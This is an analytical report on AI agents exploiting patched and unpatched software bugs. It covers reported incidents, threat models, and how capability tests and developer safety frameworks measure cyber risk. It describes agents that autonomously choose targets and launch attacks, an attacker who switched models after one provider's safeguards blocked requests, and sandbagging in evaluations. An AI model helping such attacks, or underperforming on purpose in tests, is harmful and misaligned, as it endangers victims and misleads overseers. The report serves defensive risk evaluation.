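The PaperCut attacker built a project around one chosen pair of bugs, but another attacker tried to automate the whole process for any bug with a patch. The November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes exploit_agent, a system Google's analysts found on an exposed server that an attacker was using to prepare operations.

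exploit_agent uses several AI agents to compare the code of popular web applications before and after each patch announcement. The agents look for the flaw that the patch removed, draft an exploit and run it. The attacker had connected the system to several language models, both commercial frontier models and locally run ones. The system only has to be told which applications to watch, because it gets the other information it needs from the patches.

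*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes an attack that AI ran from start to finish. Google said the attackers had automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation "without a human in the loop for the first time". Two months earlier, Google had reported seeing no fully autonomous attack systems used against real targets.

The published details support a somewhat weaker claim. The server held data stolen from victims, but it also held scripts for guessing passwords and for keeping access to hacked websites, so some of the data could have come from attacks that used those scripts rather than from exploits the AI had written. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) also reports that a comment in the configuration file calls the system a "pilot". Google inferred from comments like this one that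 the operators spoke Russian, and from the victims' data that they were interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. It did not name a group or a state.

Press accounts of Google's report include no measured time from patch to exploit and no count of the patches the system turned into working exploits, so the case can't confirm the laboratory times. Web applications may also be easier targets than Firefox or Windows, since many come as readable source code and have fewer layers of protection.

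Google also suggests that attackers would build such a system because the material describing a patched flaw is finite, which may make pointing language models at n-days more efficient than hunting for zero-days (Riley). This is the argument about search uncertainty, stated in terms of efficiency.

One attacker evidently agreed, though n-days would appeal to attackers even without AI, because many sites never install patches. Attackers also still use zero-days, and Google also saw more of those in 2026.

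### Agents that used other people's exploits

An AI agent can attack known bugs without writing any exploits. On 30 July 2026, Unit 42, the security company Palo Alto Networks' research group, described a Chinese-speaking attacker who directed an agent through the messaging app Telegram. The agent, which used a DeepSeek model, listed possible targets and their vulnerabilities, obtained exploit tools and started attacks without human intervention.

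Investigators could see so much because the agent mistakenly exposed the whole operation by starting a file server in its home directory, according to UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*.

An agent like this needs even less from a patch than exploit_agent does, because somebody else has already found the bug, triggered it and written the exploit. The agent only has to choose targets and get an existing tool to work on them, and a CTF exploitation task doesn't measure either skill very well. If many n-day attacks are like this, a model with a fairly low CTF score can still do harm.

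The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that the North Korean hacking group APT45 sent AI thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse catalogued vulnerabilities and check proofs of concept. Google thinks the resulting collection of exploits would have been impractical to manage without AI. Google gives no success rate, so the thousands of prompts may not have produced many working exploits.

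Open-source tools have made agents easier to obtain. The FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had been using ARTEX, a framework built for authorised security testing, against banks, hospitals, governments and other organisations since at least August (Markovic). Google found that such tools can find and exploit simple vulnerabilities and change tactics when a target responds. They also leave conspicuous traces that make them easier to detect. A laboratory test that counts only successful exploits would not measure this weakness.

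The attackers probably chose their models deliberately. DeepSeek models appear in both the PaperCut campaign and Unit 42's case. According to UT Austin RSOC, Unit 42's attacker had also set up Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex but used neither for attacks. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked requests that broke its rules, and that it eventually disabled a linked account. Safeguards seem to have pushed this attacker towards other models without stopping the attacks. The frontier models connected to exploit_agent show that attackers haven't given up on commercial services, though it isn't clear what each model did.

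### Exploits that don't work

On 21 October 2026, developers fixed two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind many websites. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most did not work and that AI had probably written them.

A model can easily write code that looks like an exploit but doesn't work. The PaperCut attacker avoided this problem by testing everything in a private laboratory, much as researchers use a differential test. Whoever published the PHP code apparently had no such test or didn't run one.

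The broken exploits can still do some harm, because defenders have to examine them to find the few that work. They could also distort statistics on how quickly flaws are exploited. Any dataset that dates an exploit from when its code first appears online, as the Zero Day Clock once did, would record one for the PHP flaws within days, even if every published attempt had failed.

### A rumour instead of a patch

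Attackers may not always need a patch to find a flaw. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, wrote in August 2026 that his own AI agents had found a security flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about". He added that he could have been exploiting it well before the public patch. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes his account.

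A true rumour confirms that a bug exists and narrows the search to part of the program, like the short descriptions in the experiments on graded hints. Here, though, the hint came from ordinary talk among developers. In the Dirty Frag case, an outsider also worked out a secret flaw from a developer's remark, but a fix for it was already public.

One success does not show that a rumour is generally enough for agents to find a bug. Madhavapeddy is an expert who probably judged the agents' results better than most attackers could, and he knew the rumour was true. An attacker who follows every rumour would waste effort on false ones, and nobody has measured how often agents succeed with such a vague hint.

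The account still matters for how open-source projects handle fixes. Maintainers often discuss a flaw privately with other developers and companies before they publish the patch. If a leaked topic is enough to find the flaw, attackers gain their advantage before the patch is public, and w = g − t, which counts from publication, underestimates how long they can use an exploit. The programmer Simon Willison commented that such fast discovery seems incompatible with current embargo practices. According to a reader's comment under Schneier's post, Madhavapeddy's proposals include developing fixes in private and releasing software continuously.

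### A zero-day exploit built with AI

For comparison, Google's May 2026 report describes the first zero-day exploit it has found attackers holding that it believes AI helped build. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for managing computers over the web. Well-known criminal groups were planning to use it against many targets at once. Google told the tool's makers about the flaw and may have prevented the attack.

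There was no patch to read, so a person or a program had to find the bug from scratch. The bug was a mistake in the program's logic. A developer had built in an exception that contradicted the security check. Google Threat Intelligence Group argues that language models are good at noticing such contradictions, while older automatic tools mostly look for crashes and unsafe handling of data. This bug may therefore have been easier for an AI to find than a memory error in a browser would be. The exploit worked only for someone who already had a valid username and password.

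Google has "high confidence" that AI helped the attackers find the bug and write the exploit. Its published evidence comes from the attackers' script, which contained textbook formatting, long explanatory comments and a severity score that the model apparently made up. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that a model found the bug, because a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the code. The evidence doesn't show how long the search took or how many other programs the attackers had searched without success.

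The failures missing from case reports are the main problem in comparing n-days with zero-days, because a case report on a zero-day starts only after someone has found the bug.

### How common such attacks are

Attackers almost certainly use AI to exploit disclosed bugs. The PaperCut evidence is particularly good because two companies examined the campaign and agree on its main features, although both studied the same attacker's infrastructure, so their findings are not entirely independent.

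How often attackers use AI this way is much less certain. Investigators learned much of the detail about PaperCut, exploit_agent and Unit 42's attacker because somebody left a server open. If they get such a view of one operation in ten, three cases would imply about 30 operations, and if they get it for one in a hundred, about 300. This sample is also more likely to include careless attackers and those who let agents run with little supervision, since an unsupervised agent can expose its own files. Someone who asks a model to explain a patch and then writes the exploit by hand would leave hardly any trace of AI.

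The cases also don't show what would have happened without AI. Exploits for PaperCut were ready within a day, whereas Anthropic notes that the public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a serious flaw in networking equipment, took about two weeks in 2023. But the flaws may have differed in difficulty, and people could be just as quick in 2022, when Rapid7's median for notable attacks was one day. Other attackers had also exploited PaperCut's flaws before there was a patch to study. A skilled team could surely have written the exploit in four days without AI, but it is unclear whether this attacker could have, or would have kept reworking the tools for hundreds of different servers.

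The attacker's earlier attacks might help answer that question. GreyNoise had watched the same internet address attack products from Palo Alto, Citrix, SonicWall and others since early July. If the operator adopted AI agents only in late August, victim counts from before and after would provide the nearest thing to a controlled comparison. In its report, GreyNoise gives no victim counts for the earlier attacks and doesn't say whether the attacker used AI in them.

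## Threat models in which capture-the-flag scores predict more, and less

A threat model describes an attack in enough detail to judge how likely and how harmful it is. To be useful for comparing attacks with CTF tasks, it must specify the attacker, the target, the goal, and what the attacker knows at the start. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises AI companies to specify the attacker, the vulnerabilities, the techniques, the stages of the attack and its estimated impact. Goemans and colleagues use an attacker, a method and a target. Neither list includes the attacker's starting knowledge, although it largely determines how much a CTF score can predict. For example, if two criminals want to break into the same server for the same reason but only one has a patch, only that one can skip the search for a bug.

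### Attacks that start from a patch

In a mass attack on unpatched internet-facing software, the attacker wants money or access and doesn't much care who the victims are. Suppose an exploit works on only one server in 20 because versions and settings differ. It will probably fail against one chosen victim, but an attacker who tries it on 10,000 servers will get into about 500. CTF tasks leave out these differences, but that omission matters less for mass attacks than for targeted ones. The tasks also leave out published exploits, which matter a great deal in mass attacks, as the PaperCut campaign showed.

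Attackers have more time to exploit a known bug when a product inherits the open-source fix late. Maintainers have to copy each Linux fix from the main kernel into the stable and long-term versions. Distributions such as Ubuntu and phone systems such as Android build their own kernels from those versions. Pu and colleagues report that the copying often takes dozens of days, and sometimes more than half a year because somebody overlooked the fix. Attackers have exploited such delays.

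The length of the delay determines how much a faster exploit helps. The table shows how long an exploit is usable if work on it starts the day the fix becomes public.

| Delay before users get the fix | Exploit takes 30 days | Exploit takes half a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 days | Not usable | 19.5 days |
| 40 days | 10 days | 39.5 days |
| 180 days | 150 days | 179.5 days |

With a delay of 40 days, the faster exploit is usable for about four times as long. With a delay of 180 days, it is usable for only a fifth longer, because a human expert already had plenty of time. For fixes that somebody overlooked, AI therefore matters mainly because it makes exploits cheaper and lets less skilled people produce them.

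The closest CTF category is binary exploitation, in which the solver attacks a compiled program, especially the tasks that attack a kernel. But an attacker may first have to recognise a vulnerability fix that was not announced as a security fix. The product's kernel may also lack the bug, or differ enough from the main kernel that the exploit needs changes.

An attacker who has already entered a machine and wants to raise their privileges on it works in conditions even closer to a CTF. They can run code on the machine, check which version it has, and build a copy to practise on. All 21 Windows bugs that Xiao and colleagues tested were privilege-escalation bugs. However, a failed attempt is riskier than in a CTF task because it may crash the machine and alert its owner.

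Industrial and medical devices are a mixed case. Besides the fixed maintenance periods mentioned earlier, Xiao and colleagues point to guarantees of uninterrupted operation and firmware that only the vendor can change. A known bug can therefore remain usable for years, so the attacker has no need to hurry. But the attacker may be unable to reach the device from the internet or buy one for practice, and disrupting a factory or a hospital ward takes knowledge beyond how to gain control of the device's software. CTF tasks on firmware cover the software part at best.

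### Attacks that start without a patch

A spy looking for a zero-day usually has a particular victim and can't move on to an easier one. They must find a bug in software the victim uses and then stay hidden, perhaps for months. CTF tasks on finding vulnerabilities cover only part of the search for that bug.

Bespoke software, such as a bank's in-house payment system, has no public patches and usually no public copy. The attacker then has to experiment on the live system, where failed attempts can reveal them. Easy bugs may remain because few outsiders have examined the software, so it isn't necessarily harder to break. It may also contain open-source components with public patches, and exploiting the bugs those patches fix would resemble a CTF task.

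An attack on a hardened target such as a phone or a browser may need several unknown bugs. In the earlier invented example, the chance of finding and exploiting one unknown bug was 0.7%. If an attack needed two such bugs and the chances were independent, it would succeed about once in 20,000 attempts. The best models now do far better than this on some targets, but CTF scores are much weaker evidence of that than tests in which the models find real bugs.

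A whole campaign adds target selection, stealth and movement from machine to machine, which makes small differences in reliability important. A model that completes each step 95% of the time would finish a 32-step attack 19% of the time, compared with 72% for a model that completes each step 99% of the time. The two models would score almost the same on short CTF tasks. Real agents can retry failed steps, which narrows the gap, but each retry gives defenders another chance to notice.

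### Eight threat models compared

The last two columns show how much a score should change an estimate of whether a model could make the attack possible. They are judgements based on the evidence so far, not measurements. The last column assumes the testers tried hard to get the model's best performance.

| Threat model | What the attacker knows | What remains uncertain | Closest CTF category | High score | Low score |
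|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass attack on unpatched internet-facing software | The bug, and often a public exploit | Which servers are unpatched and how they differ | Web exploitation | Large rise | Small fall |
| Product that inherits an open-source fix late | The fix, which may be silent | Whether the bug is exploitable in this product | Binary exploitation, ideally of kernels | Large rise | Large fall |
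| Raising privileges on a machine already entered | The bug and the exact system | Whether the exploit is reliable and goes unnoticed | Binary exploitation | Large rise | Moderate fall |
| Industrial or medical device with rare updates | The bug, often for years | How to reach the device and cause a physical effect | Reverse engineering of firmware | Moderate rise | Small fall |
| Bespoke software with no public patches | What an outsider can see | Whether there is a bug, and where | Web exploitation without source code | Moderate rise | Moderate fall |
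| Zero-day espionage | The victim and some of its software | Whether there is a bug, where it is, and how to stay hidden | Vulnerability discovery | Small rise | Moderate fall |
| Hardened target that needs several unknown bugs | The protections to get past | Every bug in the chain | Binary exploitation, for single stages | Small rise | Large fall |
| Whole campaign | The goal | Targets, route and detection | Multi-step network exercises | Small rise | Small fall |

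A low capture-the-flag score should lower the estimate of risk only slightly for mass attacks and whole campaigns, because a model can do harm with exploits and tools that other people wrote. It should lower the estimate moderately for espionage, because a state's hackers may be able to write the exploit themselves and want help only with the search, so a model with poor exploitation skills could still be useful to them.

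### Why high and low scores carry different weight

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can carry out a certain attack, and then learns its CTF score. Let a be the probability of a high score if the model can carry out the attack, and b the probability of a high score if it can't. A high score multiplies the odds that it can by

a / b,

and a low score multiplies them by

(1 − a) / (1 − b).

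In this invented example, a is 95% for both kinds of bug, and b is 30% for patched bugs and 70% for unknown ones. b is higher for unknown bugs because many models that do well on CTF tasks still can't find new bugs in real software. The table shows how the 50% estimate changes. In the last column, weak tools or too little effort have halved both a and b.

| | High score | Low score, thorough testing | Low score, weak testing |
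|---|---|---|---|
| Patched bugs | 76% | 7% | 38% |
| Unknown bugs | 58% | 14% | 45% |

A high score raises the estimate much more for patched bugs than for unknown ones. A high score has the same effect whether testing is weak or thorough, because halving both a and b leaves their ratio unchanged. But with weak testing, a low score loses most of its value as evidence, because capable models often get low scores too.

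A high score can mislead if the model used shortcuts or remembered the answers. If that raised b for patched bugs from 30% to 60%, a high score would bring the estimate only to 61%.

High CTF scores can lead to precautions, as they did at OpenAI in 2025. GPT-5 scored 27% on the company's CTF challenges in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI then began planning as though each new model could reach its "High" level. That was a sensible response to the risk from patched bugs, but the scores were much weaker evidence of whether the models could find new bugs.

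OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal obligations, seems to reverse the asymmetry. It says that some evaluations can help show that a model hasn't reached a threshold, but that a high score doesn't prove it has. This fits the "unknown bugs" row of the table, in which a low score from a thorough test changes the estimate more than a high one. But the framework also treats a single round of test results as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. A low score can therefore rule out a threshold only if it leaves a margin for what the model could do with better tools and more effort.

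### What a low score has to rule out

The simplest inability argument relies on low scores. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one as a list of capability "red lines", with evidence that the model crosses none of them. The argument works only if a real attacker couldn't get much more out of the model than the testers did.

Goemans and colleagues describe how to test a model as thoroughly as current methods allow. Evaluators give the model tools, build an agent around it and train it further on relevant examples, stopping only when more work brings little improvement. This is expensive, and a less thorough test is enough when the threat model involves an unskilled attacker. But even a thorough evaluator may lack something that a state has, such as a private collection of vulnerabilities to train the model on.

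Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some evaluations in the first year of its safety policy lacked even basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts, though it judged the risk of seriously underestimating a model to be low. Allowing several attempts can raise a score a lot, because a model that usually fails may still succeed once. Those extra attempts are realistic, since an attacker with a laboratory copy of the target can keep trying.

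A model could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues thought in 2024 that existing models were very unlikely to be able to do this. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets the company's risk thresholds, recommends using test methods that overcome sandbagging, or else making a cautious upper estimate of what the model could do.

The tasks must also cover the kinds of bug that the attacker would use. The K-Repro agent did much worse on kernel bugs that depended on precise timing than on others. A suite of only timing bugs would have made the agent look far less dangerous than it was, since an attacker could pick the easier bugs. For an inability argument, evaluators therefore need a low score on each important kind of bug, because a model with a low average may still do well on one kind.

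Published exploits can make even a well-run test much less informative. If half the models that could help with a mass attack would do so by adapting public exploits, and would fail a test of writing new ones, *a* in the earlier example falls to about 50%. A low score then lowers the estimate for patched bugs only from 50% to 42%. Evaluators could address this by also testing whether the model can choose a public exploit and get it to work on an unfamiliar target.

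Such exploits also limit how much harm a high score implies, because attackers who can download an exploit don't need a model to write one. Anthropic makes a similar point in its draft scale for rating jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards). Its example is a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in a widely used Java component. This would have been serious in December 2021 but would add nothing today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

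For a patched bug, the model therefore gives attackers the biggest advantage between the patch's release and the first published exploit. The public exploit for Citrix Bleed took about two weeks, so a model that needed half a day would have given its user about 13 days' head start. For PaperCut, where researchers had exploits within a day, the head start would have been half a day at most.

### The inability template, step by step

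A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Goemans and colleagues build theirs from claims, the arguments that connect them and the evidence that supports them. They also list defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might fail. In outline, the template works as follows:

1. The top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
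2. The developer divides attacks into conventional and novel ones. It tests for the conventional ones, and relies on monitoring after release to catch the novel ones.
3. It breaks conventional attacks down into risk models and tests at least the easiest. If the model can't help with those, harder attacks are unlikely to be a concern.
4. It replaces each risk model with proxy tasks, such as the separate CTF suites for discovery and exploitation described earlier.
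5. It sets the passing scores by measuring how well people at different skill levels do without the model.
6. It runs the tests and argues that they brought out the model's full abilities.

The difference between n-days and zero-days matters most in step 4. Goemans and colleagues call this kind of step a substitution, because it replaces a claim about real attacks with a claim about test scores. But they don't specify whether the attacker in their example starts with a patch.

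One sentence in the template can be read to mean that a low score on either suite is enough to dismiss the threat. That makes sense for a zero-day attack by an untrained person, who needs help with both discovery and exploitation. It would be a mistake for an n-day attack, because the patch reveals most of what the attacker would otherwise have to discover, so a model could fail every discovery task and still turn patches into exploits.

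| | N-day version | Zero-day version |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the bug | Pick out the security fix among other changes, then locate the bug | Search large programs, some of which contain no known bug |
| Exploiting it | Real bugs with recent patches, and some with public exploits to adapt | New bugs, including some that need a chain |
| Information supplied | Whatever was public on the day of the patch | The software, and nothing about the bug |
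| Human comparison | People with the patch and internet search | People with the same software and budget |
| What to record | Successes, time and cost per patch | Confirmed bugs, false alarms and cost per search |

For discovery, Goemans and colleagues suggest tasks such as identifying the file that contains a vulnerability. These tasks test the search, but they reveal that there is a bug to find. A zero-day version needs programs that may not contain a bug, so that evaluators can measure how much of the model's effort is wasted and how often it reports bugs that don't exist.

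Old bugs can also distort the comparison with people working without AI. Participants with internet access may find a public exploit and do very well, so the model seems to add little, even though it might have added a lot in the week after the patch. An n-day test should therefore limit both people and models to what was public at that time.

Testing the easiest risk models first means testing n-days before zero-days. A model that can't exploit patched bugs in thorough tests is unlikely to let an untrained person exploit unknown ones. But this reasoning doesn't apply to expert attackers, who may want help only with finding bugs.

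The thresholds measure whether AI raises an attacker's skill level, but they don't account for an attacker who could stay at the same level and use AI to work through a hundred patches instead of two. This gap affects n-days in particular. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that the template should also account for larger and more frequent attacks. The cost per exploit would be a useful measure of this.

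A safety case needs regular updates. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), developers in safety-critical industries maintain theirs from the start of development until the system is retired. An inability argument can become outdated even if the model doesn't change, because people build better tools around it. Goemans and colleagues point out that a developer can't effectively withdraw an open model after release, because others can copy and redistribute it. Its developer therefore has to leave a larger margin for future improvements in the tools around it.

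### Whether n-days count in developers' safety frameworks

Large AI developers publish frameworks that set out which capabilities would require stronger precautions. The cyber thresholds in these frameworks differ considerably, and most don't mention patched bugs.

"High" is one of two cyber thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. A model reaches it by removing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". The framework describes the danger as an increase in the volume of existing kinds of attack, which fits the exploitation of patched bugs well. It is less clear whether a model that can exploit patched bugs but can't find new ones would meet the "discovery" condition.

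The "Critical" threshold, by contrast, explicitly mentions zero-day exploits. A model that could exploit every patched bug but find no new ones would not meet that part of the definition, although it might still qualify by devising novel attacks on hardened targets. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this level for Astra, and it paused any internal work with the model that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)). Acting before there is proof is reasonable when a mistake could do serious harm.

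OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses nearly the same definitions for its upper two tiers and adds a lower one, which covers help with known attack methods, including requests for publicly documented exploits. Writing a new exploit from a patch could belong to the lowest or the middle tier, depending on whether "discovery" includes finding a bug that someone else has already fixed.

Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the cyber threshold if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Attacks that use n-days count if they cause enough harm. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google also has a lower level that covers significant but not severe harm. It has no such level for cyberattacks, so a model that enabled many moderately harmful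 n-day attacks might not reach any threshold.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no cyber threshold. Its four categories are known types of chemical and biological weapons, novel types of those weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. A separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, covers cyber offence and sorts capabilities into tiers. Anthropic published it to comply with California law.

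Anthropic's safeguards take n-days into account. Anthropic blocks Claude Fable 5 from generating exploits automatically because attackers can sometimes build exploits from public reports or patches. It is more permissive about finding vulnerabilities, and aims to block only the discovery of those that other widely available models can't find. But its proposal for regulation lists large-scale vulnerability discovery, not exploitation, among four catastrophic risks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

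| | Does it mention zero-days? | Would skill with n-days alone be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | No | Probably, if it greatly increased the scale of attacks |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Yes | Not under the zero-day condition |
| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | No | Yes, if the expected harm were severe |
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* | No | No, because it has no cyber threshold |

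The definitions of harm also make n-days easy to overlook. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, but the harm must come from a single incident. N-day attacks often cause damage through many separate break-ins, which could cost far more than $1 billion in total even if none reached that amount alone.

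### Which kind of bug deserves priority

The case for prioritising n-days is that attackers already use them to do much of the harm. Attackers can choose among thousands of published bugs, many organisations take weeks to install fixes, and AI has made exploits much cheaper to develop. Evaluators can also measure this risk fairly well, because they know which bug the model should exploit and can check the result automatically.

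The main argument for putting zero-days first comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which considers novel operations, such as those that use new zero-days, generally the most serious threat because they are unpredictable and scarce. No fix exists for a new zero-day, so even careful organisations are exposed. The framework also gives priority to harm that is immediate or that nobody can feasibly remedy, whereas a patched bug has an obvious remedy. This last point is weaker for a hospital that can't update its equipment until the next maintenance period.

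The disagreement is hard to settle because it depends on how likely AI is to enable a very costly zero-day attack, and nobody knows that probability well enough to choose between 0.1% and 10% a year. Suppose AI enables 1,000 extra n-day attacks a year that cost $5 million each, for a total of $5 billion. If it also creates a 1% yearly chance of a zero-day attack that costs $500 billion, the expected cost is the same. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected cost of the zero-day attack is a tenth that of the n-day attacks, and if it is 10%, the expected cost is ten times theirs.

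The two risks are also connected. WannaCry, for example, was an n-day attack that used an exploit stolen from an intelligence agency. A model that finds many zero-days creates many n-days once maintainers fix the bugs, even if only defenders use it.

Developers can run n-day tests on every new model, using the latest month's patches, and run the more expensive searches for unknown bugs only on models that do well. Separate thresholds for n-days and zero-days would also help, because with a single threshold based on zero-days, a developer could correctly report that a model falls below it even if the model makes attacks on unpatched systems much cheaper.
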